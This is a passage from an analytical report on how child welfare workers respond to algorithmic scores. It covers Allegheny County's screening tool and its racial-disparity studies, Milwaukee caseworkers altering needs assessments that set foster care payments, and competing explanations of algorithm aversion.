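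Screeners who say the score lacks context are making a more specific objection than the Pennsylvania judges who feared that a formula overlooks the individual, because a screener can name the missing fact and a supervisor can check it. But a screener who suspects that a parent made a report in retaliation may have heard only one side, and a parent with a grudge can still be telling the truth. The researchers did not follow these families to see whether the workers' extra information led to better decisions.

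### Learning the score by guessing it

The workers had learned how to run the tool, but few remembered being told which facts it used or how much each counted. The county published technical documents online but deliberately told its own staff little, to keep them from manipulating the entries. Screeners therefore developed their own theories of how the tool worked. They would "gamble on what this score's gonna be", discuss surprising results across their desks, and run the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

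Many of their theories were at least partly right.

| What workers believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children raise it | Largely correct |
| More people on the report raise it | True of parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but more children in the home lowered it |
| Using public services raises it | Records of substance abuse raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records no longer counted |
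| The current allegation makes little or no difference (some workers) | The broad type of allegation had counted since 2018 |

Mistakes in these theories could affect families. One supervisor still listed public assistance among the things that raised scores. A supervisor who believes this may discount a high score for a reason that no longer applies, although other records common among poor families could still raise the score.

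Keeping the workers uninformed did not completely stop them from entering data strategically. One participant believed that the allegation type affected the score and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when doing so might raise the score unfairly. The screeners who removed a relative and ran the tool again were mostly trying to understand the tool, unlike the Virginia pretrial officer who tested answers to see which recommendation they produced.

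Kawakami and colleagues credit the political scientist Virginia Eubanks with an earlier account, in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, of workers who could often predict the score. Eubanks argued that the first version of the tool, which still used public assistance records, was biased against poor families, and she worried that the county might one day save money by letting the software decide. If screeners can usually guess the score from the file, they learn little from it. It is most useful when it surprises them, but only if they can find out the reason. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change to the entries, and another worker compared using the tool to "religious faith".

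### Pressure not to override too often

Supervisors and screeners knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode the high-risk default. No one had given them a limit, such as the 15 per cent for Virginia's pretrial agencies, but they felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. "Someone's watching," said one supervisor. Some workers admitted agreeing with a high score against their own judgement so that nobody would accuse them of not using the tool.

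Overriding a score also took more work because the worker had to write an explanation. The designers intended this to make workers reflect and to let them report possible errors, but many workers saw no point in it. They rarely heard back, and when they did, they were usually told why the score was right. Workers believed they now disagreed with scores less than they once had.

The investigators whom screeners sent to families, by contrast, complained about visits that seemed unnecessary. A supervisor could not easily justify such a visit by citing the score, because investigators were not allowed to see it. While researchers watched, this supervisor closed a report with a score of 13, partly to avoid adding to the investigators' workload.

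Workers' accounts of their own independence were not always reliable, so interviews alone could miss the score's influence. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation, but then switched from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was below the level that triggers the default.

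The records suggest that workers had some power to depart from the score, at least at first. Between August 2016 and May 2018, supervisors overrode the default for 21 per cent of the children whose scores called for an investigation. Most of the period the interviewees described came later, so this figure can't confirm or refute their belief that overrides had become rarer. Monthly override rates since 2018 would show whether they had.

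### Safety now, or removal within two years

Screeners want to know whether a child is safe now, so they ask whether there is food in the fridge, whether a parent is drunk and whether the child has been hurt. The score forecasts whether the child will be removed from home within two years, and workers said this often had little to do with the decision they had to make. A high score can accompany a minor allegation.

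The county chose the longer period deliberately. A deputy director complained in 2018 that screeners concentrated on the immediate allegation, and said that getting them to trust the score "is a process". There is a good argument for looking beyond the allegation, since a minor report may be the only warning about a family with serious and growing problems. Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners had other difficulties besides a lack of trust. Some thought it wrong to investigate a family because of a distant risk. Others accepted the idea but did not know how much weight to give a forecast of high risk when the present allegation was mild.

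Workers also doubted that removal was the right thing to predict. One pointed out that an investigation itself makes removal more likely, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children". Others said that many children enter foster care because of conflict with a parent, without any abuse. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still online in October 2026, describes the score as the likelihood of "experiencing harm" within two years. That wording is simpler than "court-ordered removal", but it hides the workers' distinction between removal and harm.

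All four supervisors and some screeners found the score useful when they were undecided. One screener thought it could correct for personal bias in reports about dirty homes, where screeners can easily mistake different standards of cleanliness for danger. Scores between about 10 and 14 were the least helpful, and workers generally disregarded them, as Eiermann and colleagues also found.

### The racial gap under the score alone

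Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy based on the score alone, which would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no one else. The policy would have investigated 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with nine points in the workers' decisions.

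In April 2022 the county told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent them a new set. Two days later the same team published Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, with these results:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Corrected gap | Gap as first published |
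|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Score alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9 points |

The main finding still holds in the corrected figures, where the gap was more than twice as wide under the score alone as in workers' decisions. But the gap in workers' decisions hardly changed after the tool was introduced, so workers may have continued to decide much as they had before.

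Workers departed from the hypothetical policy in both directions. In the original data, they declined to investigate 22.3 per cent of all Black children and 17.6 per cent of all white children despite scores of 15 or more. They also investigated 13.1 per cent of all Black children and about 19.5 per cent of all white children despite lower scores. (Cheng and colleagues print 29.5 per cent for the last figure, but their totals give 19.5.) These choices together account for the whole reduction in the racial gap from 20 points to nine.

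The size of the gap depends on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers' decisions did. In the corrected data, however, the policy would have investigated about 59 per cent of Black and white children taken together, compared with the workers' 47 per cent. A cut-off of 18, the level for a default investigation, gives a smaller gap of 11.7 points, still wider than the workers' gap.

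A narrower gap is not necessarily fairer. If Black children in these reports were in more danger, some difference in investigation rates would be justified, and overriding high scores could leave children at risk. Cheng and colleagues tried to assess this by comparing decisions with later events. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. The score alone at first seemed more accurate than the workers, at 51 per cent to 46.5, but in the corrected data the workers were ahead by 50.4 per cent to 48.4. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could claim either was more accurate. A more basic problem with the test is that nobody can observe what would have happened if the county had made the opposite decision.

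The interviews suggest some plausible reasons for the narrower gap. Nine workers thought the model overrated families with long histories in public systems, who in this county are more often Black. Five screeners said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported. One described a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. The screener believed the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white. Others said they paid no attention to race, and one supervisor said the smaller gap was an unintended outcome.

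Workers gave these explanations after the researchers had shown them charts of the racial gap, and the decisions in the charts were three to five years old. Five of the nine screeners had never worked in the office without the tool, so they could not compare it with earlier practice.

### How a default can also narrow the gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues claim, seemingly to the contrary, that the tool reduced racial disparities in workers' decisions. They studied 79,725 reports made between 2010 and September 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the gap shrank by 3.3 points afterwards. It shrank most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, falling by 6 points from 9.2.

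Both findings can be true. Suppose 30 of 100 Black families and 20 of 100 white families have high scores. Without a default, screeners investigate 24 of the high-scoring Black families and 12 of the white ones. With a default, they investigate 90 per cent of the high-scoring families in each group, or 27 Black families and 18 white families. The difference falls from 12 to nine, even though the score still flags more Black families. The default narrows the gap because screeners had been investigating high-scoring white families less often than high-scoring Black families.

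Supervisors can therefore make decisions more equal among families with the same score by following the default, and more equal between the groups when their scores differ by overriding it. But if supervisors made most of their exceptions for white families, those exceptions would widen the gap, as bail judges' did in Kentucky.

Rittenhouse and colleagues assume that investigation rates for Black and white children would have followed similar trends without the tool, which is hard to verify. The overall gap grew again in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring families lasted. Two of the three researchers built the tool and have interests in a data consulting company. The published paper estimates that the tool cut the gap among the highest-risk reports by 65 per cent, down from 83 per cent in an earlier draft that the county's 2024 review relied on.

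They dismiss the comparison by Cheng and colleagues as purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without human supervision. The comparison is still useful for judging a change in the default. If the county applied the default to lower scores, or made exceptions harder to approve, its system would become more like the unsupervised one in the comparison.

A score may also reduce disparities without the default. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another child protection system, found that access to a score reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-scoring children. The effect may differ in places with different families and workers.

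### When some of the scores were wrong

For roughly the first year and a half, a software fault caused the tool to show incorrect scores for some reports. This made it possible to test whether workers would follow a wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared workers' decisions with both the score shown and the correct score.

Decisions in 2016 and 2017 were closer to the estimated risk of removal than decisions made before the tool was introduced. When the displayed score was wrong, however, decisions matched the correct score better than the one workers had seen. This suggests that workers used the tool without following it blindly. It is also reassuring about default investigations, because a supervisor who knew the file could still override one based on a wrong score.

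The result does not show that anyone noticed the errors, because the correct score summarises records that workers could read for themselves. A screener who read those records and never looked at the score would also have made decisions closer to the correct score. The shift after the tool arrived makes it unlikely that everyone ignored the score, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in the office. Rittenhouse and colleagues also note that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports and that most wrong scores were close to the right ones, so this was not a severe test. Workers might have done worse with a score that was badly wrong but believable.

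Kawakami and colleagues say their observations support the idea that workers cross-checked scores against other information. They saw workers do this in 2021, but with a later version of the tool and after the county had fixed the fault. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners chose to investigate more often than junior or temporary staff when reports had the same characteristics and displayed score.

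### The county's defence and a federal inquiry

County officials argue that without the score, decisions would fall to a hurried person with too many records to read. In the National Criminal Justice Association's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, the county's human services director, Erin Dalton, says that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The county says that before it adopted the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Those figures use the model's definition of risk, so they would not persuade a screener who rejects that definition.

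The independent evidence on accuracy is mixed. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes a county-commissioned study that used statistical comparisons over time because there was no randomised trial. According to Cheng and colleagues, the study found that decisions to investigate became more accurate, while decisions to close a report may have become slightly less accurate.

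The county publicly replied to Eubanks in January 2018. Its technical documents say that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45 per cent of families. That weakens the claim that benefits always raised a family's score, but the figure does not cover the other 55 per cent. In May 2022 the county also disputed parts of an Associated Press article on racial disparities. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that later that month researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where most of Cheng's team worked, responded to inaccuracies in the article's account of their research.

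In its 2024 review, the county used Kawakami and colleagues' findings as evidence that screeners used the tool cautiously. It also acknowledged that staff did not understand the score and that some felt pressured to follow it. It promised a training module on how the model works, a clearer display (possibly with separate scores for different outcomes), and individual feedback on overrides. Training would address the workers' main complaint. Feedback could also help if it told them what later happened to the children, but staff who already think the analytics team is watching them may take the feedback as another warning not to disagree with the score.

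The tool was still in use in late 2026, with supervisors making the final decisions. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the county's use of the algorithm discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. The department does not appear to have announced a result. Parents would struggle to raise the issue because neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to know the scores, according to an earlier AP investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center.

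## A child welfare agency where scores also set foster care payments

Allegheny County built its screening tool for a single decision, but Wisconsin used a form designed to describe a foster child's needs to set the foster parents' pay as well. Caseworkers at a Milwaukee agency responded by changing answers on the form, usually to raise the payment but sometimes so that a child would match the only home with a free bed.

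### Two papers and one set of interviews

The agency is a private non-profit that does child welfare work under contract to Wisconsin's Department of Children and Families. It served about 900 families and 1,300 children at the time of the research. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2023) places it in Milwaukee, and the acknowledgements of an earlier paper identify it as SaintA, now Wellpoint Care Network.

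*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) draws on eight months of fieldwork at the agency, from August 2019 to March 2020. Devansh Saxena observed 55 meetings. Fifteen were planning meetings early in a case, and 40 were consultations about how to move a child from foster care to a permanent home with their parents, adopters or a guardian. He then interviewed 20 staff for 45 minutes to an hour each.

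Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, extended the fieldwork to two years and 80 meetings. They also report 20 interviews, almost certainly with the same people interviewed for the first paper, since the listed job titles and years of experience match.

Only two of the 20 people interviewed were case managers, the staff who work directly with families, because most people leave that job within two years. Eight were supervisors, all of them former case managers. The researchers interviewed no foster parents, and foster parents settled their pay with the case manager and supervisor, outside the consultations. The evidence that workers altered scores therefore comes mostly from what staff said. It is still fairly strong evidence that the practice existed, since 18 of the 20 acknowledged it even though it reflected badly on their agency. It can't show how many scores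 workers altered or by how much.

### Four tools in daily use

The form used to set foster care payments, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), has 104 items covering eight areas of a child's life. Its designers wanted to give the people involved with a child a common way to describe the child's needs, so that they could plan services together. CANS rates needs instead of forecasting an event, so its result isn't strictly a risk score. But the state uses fixed rules to turn the ratings into decisions, so workers have the same reason to care about the total as they would with a risk score.

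Staff also used three other tools. The Anti Sex-Trafficking Response Tool lists warning signs for children over ten, such as unexplained money or an older partner whom the child won't discuss. One serious sign, or three lesser ones, means the worker must refer the child to a specialist team. The Legal Permanency Status tool rates the quality of a child's current placement and records obstacles to a permanent home. The last tool, Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei), which the agency developed itself, helps a team discuss how trauma has affected a child and what to do about it.

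| Tool | Who required it | What followed from the answers | What staff did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANS | The state | Foster parents' pay, level of foster home, mental health services | Altered answers to get the result they wanted |
| Anti Sex-Trafficking Response Tool | The state | Compulsory referral to a specialist team | Made the referrals and complained about them |
| Legal Permanency Status | The state | A record of the placement's quality and of obstacles | Often filled it in at the end of a meeting |
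| 7ei | The agency | Team discussion and a plan for the family | Used it to organise their meetings |

### From a child's needs to a monthly payment

The state needed a standard way to set each foster family's pay, and the department chose to link it to the child's mental health needs. This was sensible, because a child who needs constant supervision and several appointments a week costs more to look after. One supervisor told the researchers that foster parents of such children should be paid more and that the agency needed a standard for deciding how much.

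According to a leaflet from the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families (2026), the monthly payment has up to three parts. The basic rate depends on the child's age, the supplemental rate depends on the assessed needs, and an exceptional rate can cover support that the other two do not. The three together cannot exceed $2,000.

CANS also affects where a child can live. Wisconsin certifies foster homes at levels 1 to 5, and parents at the higher levels have more training. A Wisconsin Department of Children and Families rule bars a home from taking a child whose needs are above its level unless the agency finds that there is enough support and grants an exception.

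A caseworker completes CANS within 30 days of a new placement and then every six months. The worker should also talk to teachers and others who know the child, but because caseloads were high, most spoke only to the foster parents, whose own pay depended on what they reported.

Suppose a nine-year-old girl lives in a home certified at Level 3. The basic rate below is the actual 2026 rate for her age, from a Wisconsin Department of Children and Families form. The points, the value of $50 a point and the rule that 12 points puts a child at Level 4 are invented.

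| | Outbursts rated moderate | Outbursts rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Points for outbursts | 2 | 6 |
| Points for everything else | 8 | 8 |
| Total points | 10 | 14 |
| Supplemental rate | $500 | $700 |
| Basic rate | $495 | $495 |
| Monthly payment | $995 | $1,195 |
| Child's level of need | 3 | 4 |
| Can she stay in this home? | Yes | Only with an exception |

One higher rating adds $200 a month to the foster parents' payment, or $1,200 by the next review. A worker who is afraid of losing those foster parents has a reason to enter "severe".

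But if the girl's outbursts really are severe and no Level 4 home has room for her, the worker has a reason to enter "moderate" so that the Level 3 home can take her. Saxena and Guha report this practice too. The foster parents then receive $200 less to look after a child who is harder to care for than the form indicates. The two reasons for altering a score can conflict because the same answers determine both the payment and the placement.

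### Why workers changed the answers

Most staff immediately recognised CANS as the "rate-setting tool". They raised scores mainly because good foster homes were scarce. Foster parents who could not afford to keep a child sometimes gave notice, and the child had to move again. Repeated moves make it harder for children to form lasting relationships, so workers tried to save placements any way they could. They also thought the basic rate was too low.

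According to one supervisor, some foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child regarded that as their "standard rate" and demanded it for the next one. Staff said that most foster parents did their best for the children, but that a few took in several children and ran fostering like a business.

Staff also altered scores because the form covers only the past 30 days. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. The child was well when the assessment was due, so staff raised the scores in advance. This is the most defensible example in either paper, because the altered score described the child's needs over the coming months better than the accurate one did.

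Workers also complained that CANS did not account for what the agency could offer. It might recommend a residential centre that had no openings, or a highly trained foster family when the child would do better with relatives. One boy withdrew completely in a wealthy couple's five-bedroom house, then thrived with his aunt, who had two bedrooms and five other children. CANS has no item for a child's need to be with family. Even when everyone agreed that a child should live with relatives, some relatives could not afford to make their homes meet the safety rules.

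A supervisor pointed out that, instead of altering scores, workers could officially request the exceptional rate, which might cover transport, therapy or school activities. But this took extra time and a supervisor's approval, and workers seldom thought of it until they were submitting a CANS form due the next day. Their annual performance reviews also depended partly on submitting the forms on time. Foster parents can ask for a new rate at any time and appeal if they still disagree, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families (2025). Gaming CANS was the quickest way for caseworkers to exercise discretion, but Saxena and colleagues overstate the case when they describe it as the only way.

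Court dates distorted a different tool, Legal Permanency Status. One consultant said that a placement was rated "Good" as soon as the court set a hearing, although the child might wait another three years for a permanent home. Federal law requires a state to move to end the parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the past 22 months in foster care, but neither paper shows that this deadline led workers to alter CANS scores.

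### Cheating or repair

New caseworkers learned from colleagues how to alter scores without attracting attention. Eight of the 20 interviewees did not consider the resulting decisions unethical or unsound. The agency's programme director said that staff interpret and bend policy to make it work for people, and that if this was gaming the algorithm, "we are gaming all policy". A supervisor disagreed, saying that "children are being exploited for payment".

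Saxena and Guha prefer to call it "repair work", meaning the extra labour of making a badly designed system function. The term suits the worker who prepared for a child's yearly illness. It fits less well when a worker gives in to a foster parent who wants the same payment as last time, though the worker may be trying to spare the child another move.

Whatever the motive, a raised score could affect the child, because CANS also recommended mental health services. A case manager described children going to therapy for problems that their foster parents had exaggerated. A therapist would ask why the child was so sad, and the child would answer, "I'm not sad." The agency had to pay for these sessions, and the child was told by another adult that something was wrong.

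Honest scoring also meant that foster parents could lose money by helping a child improve. If the girl in the example really had severe outbursts and her foster parents helped her control them, the next assessment would cut their pay by $200 a month. A supervisor complained that parents who took children to therapy and activities could end up with half the rate of parents who made no effort. Policymakers had expected payments to fall as children improved, but the agency's data specialists described cases where payments kept rising, which they attributed to altered scores.

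The state had tied CANS scores to foster care payments before the Milwaukee workers began altering them, and the workers were responding to that change in the form's purpose. The Virginia pretrial officer who re-entered answers to see where a recommendation fell was using an instrument that the state had not given a second use. Dislike of algorithms is a poor starting point for explaining what the Milwaukee workers did, since most of them did not think of CANS as an algorithm until the interviewer raised the idea.

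However, the fieldwork began after the state had tied foster care payments to CANS scores, so it can't show how accurate the scores were before, and they may already have been biased. An earlier study cited by Saxena and Guha found that caseworkers were much less likely than clinical therapists to record mental health needs, because caseworkers had to find a provider and arrange an appointment for each need they recorded. Therapists were paid to treat the needs they found. Removing the link to payments might therefore leave caseworkers with a reason to score children too low.

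Comparing how therapists and caseworkers rate the same children, in cases where pay is at stake and cases where it is not, would help to separate these effects. The state could also keep CANS for planning care and use a separate form for the costs of looking after a child. Foster parents would still push for more money on the second form, but they would have less reason to distort the child's clinical record.

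### Seven scores and no total

Staff spoke much more warmly about 7ei. Its seven headings include a child's ability to control strong emotions, the child's relationships, and how well the caregivers understand the effects of trauma. A team scores them together and discusses what might help. If the score for emotional control falls, a clinical supervisor joins the discussion and the team agrees on what to do next. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees liked that this helped them come up with ideas. One idea was to get a family to do something they had never done together, such as having a picnic, instead of sending everyone to therapy.

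The agency's leaders had refused to combine the seven scores into one index because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate a single number. No one's pay depended on the scores, so a worker would gain nothing by exaggerating a child's difficulties in a 7ei meeting, and would also have to persuade colleagues who knew the case.

The agency had also trained staff in the theory behind 7ei, paid for specialist advice and set aside time for the meetings. Any of these could explain why people liked the tool, and so could its origin in their own agency. The comparison with CANS therefore can't show that the design of the form made the difference. Eleven interviewees also said that 7ei added to an already heavy workload, and it was of little use when a court or district attorney opposed sending a child home. Staff often mentioned a study showing that the tool worked, but only the programme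 director could find a copy.

Staff valued some parts of the trafficking tool and resented others. Thirteen interviewees appreciated learning about warning signs they had not considered, but 15 disliked the compulsory referral. One supervisor had to refer a 12-year-old boy with a history of sexual trauma, although staff had known him for years and understood his behaviour. The specialist team received so many unnecessary calls that it had less time for children in real danger.

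Staff seem to have wanted the information without the automatic consequence. But neither paper reports that they altered answers on the trafficking form, even though it also compelled them to act. Perhaps this is because no foster parent was asking them for a higher score. Or workers may have altered those answers too, and the interviewers, who already knew about CANS, heard less about it.

### What a later model would learn

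Altered answers stay in the records after the payment is made. Over the past decade, developers have increasingly trained child welfare models on old assessments, and a developer could not easily tell which CANS scores were accurate.

Suppose 40 of 100 foster children have severe outbursts, but workers rate 60 as severe because they raise the ratings of 20 others to get their foster parents more money. Over the next year, 20 of the 40 children with severe outbursts lose their placement, as do two of the 20 whose ratings were raised. A model trained on these records would estimate that a child rated severe has about a 37 per cent chance (22 in 60) of losing a placement. The real rate was 50 per cent for the children with severe outbursts and 10 per cent for those whose ratings were raised. The model would therefore underestimate the risk for the children who most needed help and overestimate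 it for those with raised ratings. More records with the same bias would not correct this.

Answers changed to fit an available home would cause a different problem, because a model trained on them to recommend placements would treat them as evidence of what children needed, when they partly reflect which homes had room that month.

Standard accuracy checks might miss these errors if they relied on the same records. The study of Washington State's risk form by Saxena and colleagues shows why, although no one there was known to be altering scores for money. Their model matched the form's overall rating in 80 per cent of higher-risk cases and about 87 per cent of lower-risk ones. But that rating was itself a caseworker's judgement, so a model could match it closely and still be wrong about the children.

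This consequence is likely, but the researchers did not observe it, because neither Milwaukee paper trained a model on altered CANS scores. They do report that the state already used an algorithm to estimate the chance that a child would return to the system, but they don't say whether it used CANS scores. The agency could not easily investigate, because it had to enter its cases in the state's database but could not download them to study its own practice.

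### From scores to casenotes

The researchers have since looked for better evidence in casenotes. In *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022) argued that casenotes are more credible than other administrative data. That is plausible while no payment depends on them, but if the state began using them to set rates, workers would have the same reason to exaggerate in them. Saxena also warns that casenotes contain biases of their own.

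Moon, Tamura and colleagues, including Saxena and Guha, tested language models on casenotes from a large Canadian child welfare agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026). The agency was worried that some families stayed under its supervision for too long, so the team used the models to track whether the notes showed progress towards the goals in each family's plan. The models could point out progress and gaps, but they missed developments that only someone with social work training would recognise, and staff most wanted help with those. The team mainly used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that it could run on local computers to protect families' privacy. Newer models might do better. The study tested the models on records, so it does not show how caseworkers would respond to the models.

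A shortage of foster homes led Milwaukee staff to alter scores. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that when an agency ranks people by need and helps those at the top first, a shortage can create a disparity between groups. Suppose two groups have 100 people each. The highest category contains ten people from the first group and one from the second, and the next category contains 40 from the first and 49 from the second. If the agency can help 100 people, it helps half of each group. If it can help only 11, people in the first group are ten times as likely to get help, although neither the ranking nor anyone's needs have changed. Foster homes are limited in the same way, and a more accurate CANS score would not create more of them.

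The researchers also turned to decisions made before a tool is in use. *AI Mismatches* (2025) is about identifying possible harms before anyone develops a system, and *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) is about involving the people affected in the design.

According to its June 2026 leaflet, Wisconsin still bases the supplemental foster care rate on a child's assessed needs and requires a review at least every six months. This link between needs assessments and payments gave caseworkers a reason to alter scores.

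## Rival explanations of why practitioners resist scores

Foster care payments gave Milwaukee's caseworkers an obvious reason to alter scores. At the other sites nobody earned more for a particular answer, and researchers have offered six general explanations of what staff did, each of which fits some sites well and others badly. Staff may lack confidence in algorithms, want to protect their skill and independence, fear blame, or know something the formula leaves out. The instrument may fit badly with the organisation's routines. Or officials may use scores to legitimise their decisions, citing them only when they help.

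### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

The usual theory of algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with nearly 2,400 participants. In the first, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done, while a statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants saw 15 rounds of results for the model, some for themselves, some for both, and some for neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

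In the study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were more accurate than theirs. Among participants who saw both sets of results, the model's practice forecasts missed by about 23 percentile points on average and their own by about 27. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among participants who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

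If this also happens in courts and agencies, staff would start out fairly willing to use scores and turn against them as they see the scores fail. But most staff get far less feedback than the 15 rounds in the experiment. Allegheny's call screeners rarely heard what happened to a family. A bail judge mainly sees errors in which a low-scoring defendant commits a crime after release, because a high-scoring defendant held in jail has no chance to prove the score wrong. Bail judges would therefore lose confidence in low scores in particular. The closest parallel to the experiment in the fieldwork comes from Allegheny, where a supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason.

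Later studies changed the theory of algorithm aversion a good deal. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. This suggests that judges would use advisory scores, since they can depart from them freely, but Pennsylvania's judges ignored theirs. The comparison is loose because the study's participants earned money for accuracy and judges do not. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement.

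MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies that tried to reconcile conflicting results on attitudes to AI. It found that people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. Judges who insist on seeing the individual defendant plainly think their work calls for such treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and argued that it often results from how researchers study it.

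*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) describes several mechanisms behind algorithm aversion, including a wish for agency and control. Used that broadly, the term "algorithm aversion" names the behaviour without explaining it. The narrower claim that people lose confidence in algorithms is more useful because fieldwork can show it to be wrong. This claim fits Milwaukee worst, since most staff there did not think of the form as an algorithm.

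### Why enthusiasts ignored the Pennsylvania instrument

Brayne and Christin attribute resistance to fears of deskilling and of closer surveillance by managers. If they are right, resistance should be strongest among people who have the most skill to lose or whose managers could use the data against them.

Some experimental evidence supports the part about skill. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants bet on the model more readily when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. They suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom an algorithm threatens to replace. The comparison is tentative because it spans separate experiments, but it resembles how judges in several states tend to recommend risk scores for less experienced colleagues. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which subject experts relied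 less on algorithmic forecasts and did worse as a result.

Fear of deskilling fits the Pennsylvania case worst. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss points out that even committed supporters of risk assessment ignored the state's instrument. A narrow majority of her 15 judges favoured using such instruments at some stage of a criminal case. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred the county's own assessment, which covers much more of what a judge would otherwise work out alone. A judge who feared deskilling should have found that assessment more threatening than the state's instrument, which only puts two words on a form.

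Pruss notes that Brayne and Christin found the strongest resistance where a tool had also become a way to monitor staff, which she calls function creep. Pennsylvania had not used its instrument this way, and she attributes the resistance there to poor communication and a poor fit with county habits.

The disagreement is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that distrust and anxiety about automation cannot explain the judges' behaviour, but the discussion says only that fears of deskilling and surveillance are unlikely to be the entire cause. The discussion also reports some such fear, along with hostility to limits on discretion, particularly in Philadelphia.

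Brayne and Christin's best reply would be that most of these judges were not resisting anything. Judges can't fear a notation they have never noticed, and they have little reason to fear one that nobody uses to monitor them. Brayne and Christin's theory would therefore predict little resistance where Pruss found non-use. The reply is good, but it limits their explanation to tools that staff know about and feel threatened by. It also raises the possibility that some of the people who ignored the printouts in Christin's own courts were indifferent rather than afraid.

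Defenders of the deskilling explanation could also drop the claim about skill and keep the one about autonomy. The county assessment came from the local probation department, in a report that the judge could order, whereas the state instrument came from the body that writes the sentencing guidelines. One judge complained that the legislature was trying to give judges "more narrow options". A judge might welcome help from the local probation department and resent it from the state. This explains the enthusiasts better than deskilling does, but it doesn't explain why most judges accepted the sentencing guidelines, which came from the same state body.

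A third reply is that professionals resisted the instrument before it reached the judges. Lawyers and probation chiefs helped persuade the Commission to weaken it, so their resistance may partly explain its uselessness. But their recorded objections were mostly about bias and workload, and showing that they feared deskilling would require separate evidence.

Pruss has the stronger case in Pennsylvania, and evidence from Kentucky gives her explanation some support too. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* reports Stevenson's finding that judges' use of the instrument rose sharply, then fell equally sharply as official support for it waned. The judges presumably had as much skill to protect at the end as at the start, so a wish to protect it probably doesn't explain the change. But poor fit and poor communication explain much less in State A, where child protection workers who understood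 the risk form well still adjusted their answers.

### Fear of blame and missing facts

Stevenson attributed harsh bail decisions to fear of blame, and a Virginia pretrial officer explained his own recommendations in much the same way. If fear of blame explains resistance to scores, we would expect officials to depart from them mainly on the side of caution, and more often after a bad case makes the news.

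*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* describes a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges were more likely to make harsh decisions that departed from the scores after police arrested an unrelated local defendant, who had been released, for a violent crime. Neither professional pride nor missing information easily explains the change, since the judges had learned nothing new about the person in front of them. They may have feared bad publicity if someone they released committed a crime, or the arrest may have made every release seem more dangerous.

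Allegheny fits the blame-avoidance explanation worst. Supervisors there overrode the default investigation for about a fifth of the children whose scores triggered one, and had to record their reasons. If one of those children later came to harm, the file would show that a supervisor had overridden a warning. A supervisor concerned only with avoiding blame would have sent an investigator every time.

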